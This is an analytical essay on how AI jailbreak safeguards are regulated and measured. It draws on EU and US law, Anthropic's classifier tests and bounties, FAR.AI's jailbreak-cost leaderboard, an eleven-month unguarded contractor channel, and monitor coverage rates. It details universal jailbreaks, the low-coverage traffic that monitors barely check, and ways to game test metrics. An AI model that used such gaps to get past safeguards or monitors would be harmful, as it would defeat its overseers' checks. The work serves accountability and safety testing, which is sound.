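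The drafters attached no indicator to their commitment on safety mitigations, which covered refusals, filters and restricted access. They explained that the field "has few established solutions that are known to work" and that a fixed list of mitigations might become outdated or even counterproductive. They preferred an "outcome-based approach", in which developers would match mitigations to the risk. These are good reasons not to prescribe particular safeguards, but weaker reasons not to measure the ones a developer has chosen, because an outcome-based rule requires a way to tell whether the outcome has been achieved.

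At that stage, the drafters wrote that the final Code would contain more detailed indicators. They sketched a rule under which a model with capability X would need mitigations Y, "tracked by Z KPIs". Such a rule could have included a target for jailbreak resistance.

Three months later, the drafters reversed course. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had no indicators, and the drafters told readers not to expect any in the final version. They said they had instead "sharpened the reporting Commitments" and concentrated on clarifying and simplifying the text.

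They gave no fuller explanation. Their general principles were to avoid unnecessary proxy metrics, which developers might satisfy without becoming safer, and to keep the Code flexible as the technology changed. These principles don't provide a fuller explanation, because both had also appeared in the second draft, alongside the indicators.

The change mattered more for security. The second draft would have committed developers to protecting unreleased weights against "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors", including insiders, in line with RAND's SL3. It would also have required them to encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security. In the final version, each developer sets its own security goal, and the RAND report is only an example of guidance it might compare itself with. Although SL3 is a grade rather than a probability, it would have given all developers the same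 minimum.

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore ask how often a safeguard fails under attack, but neither the Act nor the Code sets a failure rate to judge the answer against.

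### American laws: from reasonable care to disclosure

California's legislature first tried to regulate conduct directly with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set no limit on the probability of harm, but a court would have decided what was reasonable, so a developer could have failed a standard it had not written.

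SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires disclosure instead of a duty of care. Since January 2026, a large developer has had to publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies mitigations and protects unreleased weights. The developer chooses the thresholds and decides whether to express them in numbers. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

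Under the law, California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, or that makes materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with that framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties and do not face these penalties. Large developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

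These rules would give a published safeguard number legal force. If a framework limits a model to answering 1 in 20 restricted queries, as xAI's did until June 2026, and a proper test finds that the model answers 1 in 10, the Attorney General could point to a measured breach. If the framework promised only "robust" safeguards, the Attorney General would first have to establish what the developer meant by that. A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by making vaguer promises.

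New York has moved in the same direction as California. In June 2025, its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden a large developer to release a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Like "robust", "unreasonable" sets no numeric limit, but it would have allowed a court to disagree with the developer about how much risk was too much. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

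### What auditors would measure against

An auditor needs a standard to check a safeguard against, and in most American proposals that standard comes from the developer or another private body. SB 1047 would have required yearly independent audits of whether developers complied with its rules, including the rule that each developer follow its own written safety protocol. The protocol would have had to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. This would have ruled out the vaguest promises, but each developer would still have chosen how strong its safeguards had to be.

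Illinois' SB 315 also provides for audits. When auditors judge a developer against its own framework, the result depends on how the framework is worded. An auditor can compare a measured failure rate of 4% with a promised maximum of 5%, but to verify that safeguards are "robust", the auditor must either invent a threshold or accept the developer's.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 cover the organisations that certify or audit AI. Under SB 813, as introduced, the Attorney General would approve private organisations to certify AI models, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. Each organisation would apply its own approved plan, so the certifier, rather than the developer, would choose any numeric target. This could produce real targets, but it could also lead developers to seek the most lenient certifier unless the Attorney General insisted on a common minimum.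 AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on independence and conduct. Those rules would make auditors' findings more trustworthy but would not set the level of protection auditors should require.

At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Auditing internal controls can show whether a company follows its procedures, but a company can follow them and still have safeguards that a patient attacker can defeat within hours.

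### Guidance and technical standards

Official guidance gives more detail on how to assess safeguards. NIST, the American standards agency, published a second draft of its guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, in January 2025. It advises developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure that risk, and make sure they have managed it before release. The guidance is voluntary, and each developer decides how much risk is acceptable.

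UK AISI's five-step process for evaluating misuse safeguards is closer to a template for a full target. The developer first states which outcomes the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must withstand and what it is assuming. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to reassess them after release, and explains why all of this is enough. A developer that gave a number at each step would have most of a quantitative performance target. But UK AISI does not prescribe the numbers, and a developer can complete every step without giving any.

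International standards work in a similar way. The standards body ISO publishes general rules for managing risk in ISO 31000 and, with its sister body the IEC, a version for AI in ISO/IEC 23894. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares these with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. Under ISO/IEC 23894, an organisation setting its risk criteria should consider how to define and measure likelihood and consequences, and how to keep those measurements consistent, but the standard does not specify how much risk to accept.

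Even this would improve on current practice. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies rarely explain why they chose their thresholds or link them to the likelihood and severity of harm. It is often unclear whether a given tier for biological weapons represents the same amount of risk as the corresponding tier for automated AI research. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards require companies to justify their thresholds, including the choice between numbers and words, and that companies report how they judged their mitigations to be sufficient. A company could follow this advice and keep its verbal target, as long as it justified that choice.

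European standards may eventually have more force. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the AI Act is a product safety law that relies heavily on harmonised standards, detailed operational rules written by European bodies such as CEN. The drafters of the Code described it as a possible "bridge" until such a standard exists for general-purpose models. CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, have a joint committee on AI, but the Commission's original 2023 request to them concerned "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A later standard for general-purpose models could include a common test of jailbreak resistance and a minimum result. But the standards bodies would have to keep the test current, and ISO, for comparison, reviews its standards only every five years.

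### The numbers that laws do contain

Legislators write numbers into AI law to define which models and companies a law covers and how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

| Law | Number | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ computing operations in training | When the law presumes that a model has systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; over $500 million in annual revenue | Which models the law covers, and which of their developers count as large |
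| California SB 53 | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | What counts as a catastrophe |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in training cost | Which models the bill initially covered |
| New York RAISE Act (as passed in June 2025) | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | What counted as critical harm |

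None of these numbers describes how well a safeguard works. SB 53's threshold of 50 people, for example, defines the size of the disaster that a developer must consider. It does not set an acceptable probability for that disaster, such as 1%, or a limit on how many jailbreak attempts may succeed.

Computing power is a poor proxy for danger, but it appeals to legislators because developers can calculate it and outsiders can, to some extent, check it. The experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) disagreed about its role but widely agreed that it should not be used alone to decide whether a system's risks are unacceptable. Some also worried that developers could game thresholds based on computing power and that such thresholds would quickly become ineffective.

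METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample based mainly on the Code's third draft, has the same pattern. METR used numbers to describe the danger: a chemical or biological weapon that kills more than 100 people, or an AI system that roughly doubles the pace at which AI development scales up. It specified SL3 or higher for protecting weights. To guard against people asking the model for help with such a weapon, METR proposed checking some users' identities, monitoring for misuse, and using refusal training and filters that are "adversarially robust", but it did not specify how many attacks these safeguards should stop.

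## What have tests of safeguards measured so far?

No law or framework described above sets a maximum failure rate for deployment safeguards, but developers and government testers have attacked working safeguards and published the results. Much of the detail comes from Anthropic, whose classifiers have been tested by invited testers, members of the public and two governments.

Sharma and colleagues ran the earliest of these tests. Classifiers cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%, and invited red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in a stricter prototype. Anthropic then opened a similar test to the public, and four people got past the safeguards.

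### Four people and eight questions

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the results of the public challenge. Participants had to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by classifiers. A grader scored each answer against a rubric and told participants how they had done. The rubric listed details that an unguarded model's answers often contain. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Anthropic estimates that these four needed 50 hours on average, and at least 33 hours each.

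Four in 339 is about 1 in 85, but that isn't the chance that a determined attacker would succeed. The 339 exclude everyone who failed the first question, and some of the 335 who didn't succeed may have stopped because they got bored. The 50-hour mean covers only the people who succeeded. A skilled attacker picked at random might need far longer or never succeed, while an expert who didn't enter might have needed a day.

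Participants also got feedback from a grader, which a real attacker would lack. They needed at least 40 rounds of it on the sixth question. Without a grader, a novice can't easily tell a correct answer from a plausible one. Even participants who had already answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the last one, so a method that had worked seven times still needed adjusting.

Anthropic argues that the successful answers were also worse than an unguarded model's. On seven of the eight questions, they earned on average between 59% and 75% of the unguarded score. On the remaining question, the second, they scored slightly higher than the unguarded model, 4.8 points against 4.4, although Anthropic describes the unguarded score as consistently much higher. Anthropic concedes that participants moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark. Part of the gap therefore reflects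 when people stopped trying, and someone who wanted the missing details might have got them.

In the public challenge, the pass mark varied from 42% of the unguarded score on one question to 91% on another. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 successor to the original study, also uses eight questions but sets the pass mark at half the unguarded score. That rule would have made seven of the public challenge's questions easier to pass and one harder. Hours from the two tests therefore can't be compared directly, even though the same company built both defences.

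A bigger limitation is that Anthropic never deployed the classifiers that the public attacked. The ones it deployed were smaller and had to block fewer harmless requests, and it warned that they might be less robust. They also covered a different subject. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the classifiers on Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3, initially covered only biological weapons. The 50-hour figure is good evidence that this kind of defence can make jailbreaking slow and difficult, but much weaker evidence of how long the deployed version would have resisted attack.

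Anthropic's bug bounty pays $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic calculates that the top payment comes to $520 an hour, on the working assumption that a skilled red-teamer needs 50 hours. But only people who succeed earn that rate. If one serious entrant in ten succeeded and everyone worked for 50 hours, the expected pay would be $52 an hour. A bounty that nobody claims is reassuring only if good attackers think it is worth their time. Anthropic says it will watch for jailbreaks selling for more on the black market, which would be a sign that the bounty is too low.

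### What government testers add

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers from UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found universal jailbreaks in the company's safeguards too. The testers also built an automated system that produced one. Anthropic used the findings to improve its filters.

These results suggest that the choice of attacker matters a great deal. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk assessment, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that UK AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels. He also doubts that UK AISI is close to finding everything attackers could. If he is right, a bug bounty that turns up few jailbreaks mostly shows what bounty hunters can do. The target in Anthropic's current policy, that its internal red-teamers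 should outperform its bug bounty participants, would also be weaker, because the red-teamers could meet it and still miss jailbreaks that UK AISI finds.

UK AISI has also timed its experts as they search for universal jailbreaks, and has published such measurements since its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. These times measure the effort to jailbreak, as defined in the first section. A professional team is in some ways better for measuring this than a public contest, because the attackers' skill is known and they don't quit when they lose interest. If the same team attacks one model after another, a longer time is a sign of a stronger safeguard.

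The team also learns from each test, however. Suppose two successive safeguards each take ten hours to break, but experience from the first halves the time the team needs for any safeguard. The second would have taken twenty hours without that experience, so it is a real improvement even though the time did not change. If the time rises, it understates the improvement. Times can instead overstate improvement if the testers get less access or information than before. Hours are therefore most useful when the testers also publish who attacked, what the attackers knew about the defence and what counted as success.

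### One safeguard, five percentages

Anthropic also ran automated tests on the classifiers it was about to deploy. Each result below is the share of cases in which the classifiers blocked either the prompt or the answer.

| Test material | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set of questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert-level virology questions | 72.3% |
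| Material from Anthropic's internal biology trial | 100% |
| 25 harmful biology questions, altered using known jailbreaks | 99.7% |
| Attacks from bug-bounty testing that had drawn out at least half of an unguarded answer's detail | 98.3% |

All five figures describe the classifiers that Anthropic was preparing to release. The two lowest are low partly by design, because WMDP and the virology test leave out the most hazardous material and Anthropic did not expect to block everything in them. Still, a developer that wanted an impressive number could accurately quote 100%, while a critic could just as accurately quote 64.6%.

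The 99.7% comes from about 10,000 examples, all of them versions of the same 25 questions. About 30 examples got through, and the percentage doesn't show whether they had anything in common. Thirty unrelated flukes would be of little use to an attacker, but if all thirty used the same technique, and it worked on most of the questions, the attacker would have a universal jailbreak. The test also used only attacks that Anthropic already knew about, so it could not show how well the classifiers would block a new one.

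The earlier classifiers blocked 93.1% of the bug-bounty attacks and the new ones blocked 98.3%, so attack success fell from 6.9% to 1.7%, roughly a quarter of its previous level. Red-teamers had spent thousands of hours on the earlier classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, even though those classifiers let through about 7% of these selected attacks. A developer therefore can't infer how much effort a universal jailbreak would take from the attack success rate, or the reverse.

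Anthropic also measured how well it could repair a gap in its safeguards. It split about 16,000 prompts from Sharma and colleagues' red-teaming into an earlier and a later half by date, then trained a classifier on machine-generated variations of the earlier half. Attack success on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though Anthropic says deploying it could take days.

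The repair increased the share of harmless questions that the classifier blocked, from 17.9% to 21.5% in one set of advanced biology questions. The later attacks also came from the same exercise as the earlier ones, so the test mainly shows that Anthropic can protect against similar attacks. Real attackers can change their approach, and in October 2025 researchers reported that defences with published attack success rates near zero had failed against attackers who adapted to them.

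OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models, report red-team results and also the *recall* of its classifiers, the share of harmful items in a test set that a classifier flags. Recall describes one layer of a defence, but an attacker has to get past all of them. Suppose a classifier has 95% recall, and the model behind it refuses 80% of harmful requests by itself. Then 1% of the harmful requests in the test set get through if the two fail independently, but 5% do if every request that gets past the classifier also gets past the model.

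A recall of 95% can't be ranked against Anthropic's 98.3% because the test sets differ, and recall depends as much on the mix of test items as on the classifier. Plainly worded requests are easier to catch than disguised ones, so a developer could raise the same classifier's recall by testing it on a larger share of plainly worded requests.

### Why Anthropic judged its safeguards sufficient

Anthropic's policy promised that ASL-3 safeguards would be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse, and in May 2025 the company had to decide whether this evidence was enough. It set no pass mark for any of the tests. In its safeguards report, Anthropic interpreted the promise as a largely qualitative requirement to identify the most likely ways that AI could help someone obtain and use a weapon, and to put significant obstacles in the way. It rejected a stricter reading under which the safeguards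 would have to be 100% effective.

Anthropic was most worried about universal jailbreaks that anyone could find with an internet search. It expected highly effective jailbreaks of this kind to be available on no more than about 10% to 20% of days.

This is a forecast rather than a commitment, and Anthropic gives reasons for it but no calculation. Still, it puts a number on frequency and duration combined, which Anthropic's policy did not. Anthropic says it can often fix a vulnerability within one to ten days. If each public jailbreak stayed open for five days, the forecast would allow a new one every 25 to 50 days. An outsider who kept a record of public jailbreaks could check whether they appeared more often than that.

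The difficulty would be deciding which jailbreaks to record. The forecast covers only "highly effective" ones, and Anthropic admits in a footnote that it is often unclear whether a jailbreak qualifies if it slightly degrades the model's answers.

Whether one day in five to ten is safe enough depends on what an attacker needs. Anthropic assumes that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. During a 60-day project, a public jailbreak would be available for about 6 to 12 days, and the novice would be stuck on the others. But one day with a working jailbreak would be enough if the novice could get a complete plan and follow it without further help. Anthropic considers this less likely but is not confident, and acknowledges that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little guidance.

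Anthropic also ran a small experiment to see how much a jailbreak would help. Twenty-four people with science or engineering backgrounds but no biology experience spent up to 16 hours planning how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search tools, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied a jailbreak an expert had developed. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. There was no statistically significant difference between the jailbreak group and the internet group, even though the jailbreak group got an extra day because of technical problems.

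This result supports the claim that a jailbreak can get past the classifiers and still be of little use. It is one of the more informative in the report because people experienced in biosecurity graded participants' complete plans rather than single answers from the model. But with eight people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that others would degrade the model as much.

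Anthropic concluded that it had met its standard, and it may well have been right about the main threat. Public jailbreaks for most models were easy to find at the time, and Anthropic's classifiers made jailbreaks much harder to produce. But the evidence did not have to meet any stated threshold, so nobody can say how much worse the results would have had to be for Anthropic to conclude otherwise.

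The argument also assumed that the classifiers would be running. In another footnote, Anthropic said that if its output classifiers went down and the model answered harmful queries as a result, it would treat this as somewhat worse than a period when a universal jailbreak was available. It expected such events to be rare.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

One such gap opened almost immediately and lasted until April 2026. Anthropic pays people through outside vendors to converse with its models and rate their answers, and the blocking biological classifiers were not running on any of that traffic. Anthropic disclosed this in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

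The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received a record of conversations that the classifiers would have flagged. The vendors vetted the contractors, but many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. According to The Next Web, Anthropic believes a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026.

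No attack success rate would have revealed that some traffic bypassed the classifiers. Testers calculate that rate by counting how many attacks get past the classifiers. They were attacking a version of the system in which the classifiers were on, so even a perfect measurement would have described only that version.

Even a success rate averaged over all traffic could have looked fine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of traffic is uncovered, and that attacks succeed 2% of the time where the classifiers are on and every time where they are off. If attacks were spread evenly across traffic, the overall success rate would be just under 3%, but an attacker who knew about the uncovered 1% would go there and succeed every time. Mowshowitz writes of the episode that if someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had avoided them altogether.

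Monitoring would not have revealed the gap either. With logging switched off, the contractors' traffic produced no flags, so it looked much the same as entirely innocent traffic. Staff could have told the two apart with a simple test, by sending a known forbidden request through every route to the model and checking whether the classifiers blocked and recorded it.

Anthropic had planned something close to this in May 2025. It said it would keep an inventory of its deployed models "across different surfaces", meaning the products and channels through which people reach them, and would test whether the safeguards performed consistently. But such a check covers only the routes in the inventory. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), published while the gap was open, rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". According to The Next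 Web, Anthropic had not considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. It has since revised the February rating to "low".

To look for signs of harm, Anthropic then had a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, check what contractors had written during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either good or bad purposes.

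This is fairly reassuring, but it would be more so if staff had also read a random sample of the conversations that the model did not flag, which would have let them estimate how many harmful ones it had missed. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That argument is somewhat persuasive, but the 50,000 people averaged about 2,700 exchanges each (133 million in total), which is plenty for someone to seek dozens of answers in separate conversations.

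In a smaller failure on the platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which was exposed for about two weeks without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. According to The Next Web, the company concluded that the longer gap points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

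Developers can publish coverage as a percentage, and Anthropic already does so for a different kind of monitoring, automated checks on how its models behave when its own staff use them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, lists the shares of traffic that one of these monitors examines: 25% for potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% for other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and about 0.02% for everything else. These checks look for misbehaviour by the model, not for users seeking weapons, so they could not have replaced the missing classifiers, but the published percentages let readers see which traffic is barely monitored.

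They also show that a good figure for one stage can mislead. A second stage filters false alarms out of the monitors' flags before people review the rest. Mowshowitz notes that this filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real problems. The first stage's recall, seen alone, would therefore suggest that the system catches far more than it does.

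### Who publishes what

| Quantity | Published by | Comparable across developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of test attacks blocked | Anthropic | No. The questions, attacks and pass marks are its own |
| Classifier recall | OpenAI | No. It depends on the test set and describes only one layer |
| Expert time to find a universal jailbreak | UK AISI | Only if testers' skill, access and scoring stay the same |
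| Hours needed by successful participants in a public challenge | Anthropic | No. Participants chose themselves and had a grader's feedback |
| Days on which a public universal jailbreak is available | Anthropic, as a forecast | No. "Highly effective" has no fixed meaning |
| Time needed to build and evaluate a repaired classifier | Anthropic | No. It leaves out the time taken to notice the jailbreak and deploy the repair |
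| Traffic that bypassed the classifiers | Anthropic, after the failure | No. A count of exchanges gives no share without the total |

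## Which numbers would make a claim about jailbreak robustness refutable?

None of the published test results came with a limit that the safeguard had to meet. Adding one is easy, but it is harder to find a quantity that testers can measure with the number of attempts they can make, and that a developer can't improve without also improving the safeguard.

Five measures are reasonable candidates: attack success rate under a fixed number of attempts, the effort a jailbreak takes, a classifier's miss rate at a stated false-alarm rate, how long a jailbreak keeps working, and coverage. A safeguard can do well on any one of them and badly on another, so a serious target would combine them.

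### Attack success within a fixed number of attempts

One such number is the chance that an attacker who gets a stated number of attempts succeeds at least once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 5%, an attacker succeeds 5% of the time with one attempt and 64% of the time with 20. A limit of "1 in 20", like the one xAI used to publish, could apply to a single attempt or to a series of attempts.

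Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, states the number of attempts behind its attack success rates. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes the company's tracker, which covers prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an AI system processes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. If those attacks were independent, each had about a 1 in 650 chance of success, and at least one of 150 would succeed about 21% of the time. But if a few test scenarios were always vulnerable and the rest never were, 150 attacks would succeed no more often than 15. Publishing the success rate for two different numbers of attacks would let outsiders tell these cases apart.

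To support an upper limit on p, the probability that a jailbreak attempt succeeds, testers need enough consecutive failed attempts. If n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this would happen only 5% of the time. That value solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and is close to 3/n. Fifty-nine failed attempts with no successes therefore support a claim that p is below 1 in 20, and about 3,000 support a claim that it is below 1 in 1,000.

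Refuting the limit takes a separate calculation. A safeguard with a true rate of exactly 5% would let through seven or more of 59 attacks less than 3% of the time, so seven successes would refute "below 1 in 20". One to six successes would be inconclusive.

A 59-attempt test is short, but it often fails good safeguards. A safeguard with a true jailbreak rate of 1%, a fifth of the 5% limit, has only a 55% chance of resisting all 59 attempts. With 181 attempts, testers can allow up to four successful jailbreaks and still support the 5% limit, and the same safeguard passes about 96% of the time. Developers who worry about failing because of one chance jailbreak therefore have reason to prefer longer tests.

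These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is often wrong. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on a benchmark of multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each of ten challenges, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). For users without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. If the 50 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 6%. If the five attempts at a challenge always come out the same way, there are effectively only ten independent attempts, and the bound rises to 26%.

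Grading errors can also make test results misleading. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared its automated grader with human labels on 600 responses. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. With that grader, a safeguard that never failed would appear to fail 2.3% of the time, so a large test would wrongly refute a claimed limit of 1%. Because the grader also misses successes, testers would need 77 attempts with no recorded success, instead of 59, to support a claim that fewer than 1 in 20 attempts succeed. Humans should therefore check every jailbreak the grader counts as a success and a random sample of those it counts as failures.

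Besides choosing outdated attacks, a developer can get a low attack success rate by training its classifiers on the test questions, or by repeating the test and publishing the best run. A safeguard with a true attack success rate of 5% blocks all 59 attempts in a test about 5% of the time, but a developer that runs the test ten times has a 39% chance of getting that result at least once. An outside body should therefore hold the questions, and the developer should register every test before it starts.

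Even an honest rate doesn't separate unrelated flukes from repeated uses of one universal jailbreak.

### Effort to jailbreak

Measuring effort deals with that problem because the measurement ends only when someone finds a technique that works on most of the questions. The simplest assumption is that attackers of a given skill find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, so an hour of work has the same chance of success whether it is the first or the five-hundredth.

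On this assumption, if testers find no jailbreak in T hours, the 95% lower bound on the mean effort needed to find one is about T/3. One discovery in T hours lowers the bound to about T/4.7. To support "a mean of at least 100 hours", testers need 300 hours with no discovery, or about 475 hours with one. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* (Bansal) mentions a bug bounty on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. More than 1,000 hours of work produced no universal jailbreak, so the 95% lower bound on the mean is at least 333 hours.

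Testers could refute the 100-hour claim by finding seven universal jailbreaks in 300 hours. A test based on the time to the first discovery could refute it if that discovery came within five hours. If the true mean were 100 hours, each result would happen less than 5% of the time.

FAR.AI states an attacker's effort in dollars, because hours are a poor unit when software does the searching. It assembled 1,500 attacks from known jailbreaking techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer, and ran them against four models. To reach the final round, an attack had to work on at least half of a small set of questions and then at least half of a larger set. In the final round, an attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 questions in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity.

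*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker with FAR.AI's tools could develop an attack that worked in every domain on xAI's Grok 4.5 for $58, and could break Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

Those figures cover only one kind of search. FAR.AI left out whole categories of attack, including dynamic ones, and held back some of the attacks it had. It also found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. Because the grader misses some successes, the 75% rule is stricter than it looks. If the errors were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of the questions to score 75%. FAR.AI accepts that it may have undercounted jailbreaks but doesn't think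 this changes the comparison between models. That seems right, since it found hundreds for two models and none for the other two.

A developer can increase the measured effort without improving the defence, for example by hiring weaker testers, telling them less about it or counting the hours they spend waiting for access. The measure also covers only the effort of finding a jailbreak. If the first discovery takes 500 hours and the discoverer posts it online, the next attacker can use it in five minutes.

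### Misses at a stated false-alarm rate

A classifier's *miss rate* is the share of harmful exchanges that it lets through, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless ones that it blocks. Lowering the cutoff score at which the classifier starts blocking reduces misses but increases false alarms. A developer can easily achieve a miss rate of zero by blocking everything, so a limit on misses means little without a limit on false alarms at the same cutoff.

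Anthropic moved this boundary in both directions in 2026. It launched Fable 5 with an unusually large "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. Three days later, after Amazon researchers reported a way around the model's cyber safeguards, the US government imposed export controls on it and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the model's return with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic later changed the boundary for biology so that far fewer harmless requests would trigger the classifier. A miss rate measured before that change is weak evidence of the miss rate after it.

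Suppose a developer claims a miss rate below 2% at a false-alarm rate below 0.5%. If testers run 1,000 independent harmful exchanges past the classifier, 12 or fewer misses would support the miss-rate claim with 95% confidence, and 29 or more would refute it. The testers would also have to measure false alarms with the same cutoff and confirm that the developer uses that cutoff for real customers.

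The easiest way to cheat is to draw the harmless test questions mostly from other subjects. If biology makes up 1% of traffic, a classifier could block half of the harmless biology questions and still have an overall false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The harmless test questions should therefore come from the same subject as the harmful ones.

False alarms also create pressure to loosen the safeguard later. If 100 of 10 million daily exchanges were harmful, a classifier that exactly met both limits would block 98 of them along with about 50,000 harmless exchanges, so almost none of the people who complained about a block would be attackers.

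A low miss rate doesn't show how the misses are connected or whether the other safeguards would catch them. It is also measured only on attacks somebody has already collected, so it works best as a routine check between red-teaming exercises.

### How long a jailbreak stays open

Anthropic expects someone to eventually find universal jailbreaks in the industry's models, so it matters how quickly a developer notices and fixes one. The relevant time runs from the first use of the jailbreak on the live model until the developer blocks it on every route.

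Developers would prefer to start timing their response later. Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations "immediately" once it has confirmed that a jailbreak is among the most severe. It could keep that promise even if attackers had used the jailbreak for a month before anyone confirmed its severity, and it gives no deadline for finishing the repair.

Testing the full interval requires secret attacks. Outside testers could get the developer's consent in advance without revealing the date, use new jailbreaks on the live model, record when they started, and keep trying until the jailbreaks stopped working. If the developer repaired five out of five within 72 hours, that would support the claim that it repairs at least half of such jailbreaks in time, with 97% confidence. Supporting a claim of at least 95% would take 59 out of 59, even at 95% confidence, and testers probably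 don't have that many new jailbreaks to use. Refuting a claim can take far fewer. If a developer claims to repair at least 90% in time, four late repairs out of ten would refute it.

Without planted attacks, the average repair time covers only the jailbreaks that the developer noticed. If the developer repaired nine jailbreaks in one day each but a tenth stayed open, unnoticed, for 180 days, the published average would be one day and the true average about 19 days.

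A developer could also block only the exact wording of a jailbreak and call it repaired. Testers should prepare several variations of each jailbreak and count it as repaired only when those fail too. A standard that limits repair time must also limit the total number of days on which a jailbreak is available.

### Coverage

Coverage looks like the simplest of the five numbers because it only requires the developer to know where its safeguards are running. A developer can be wrong about this, as Anthropic was when it left contractor traffic unguarded for eleven months.

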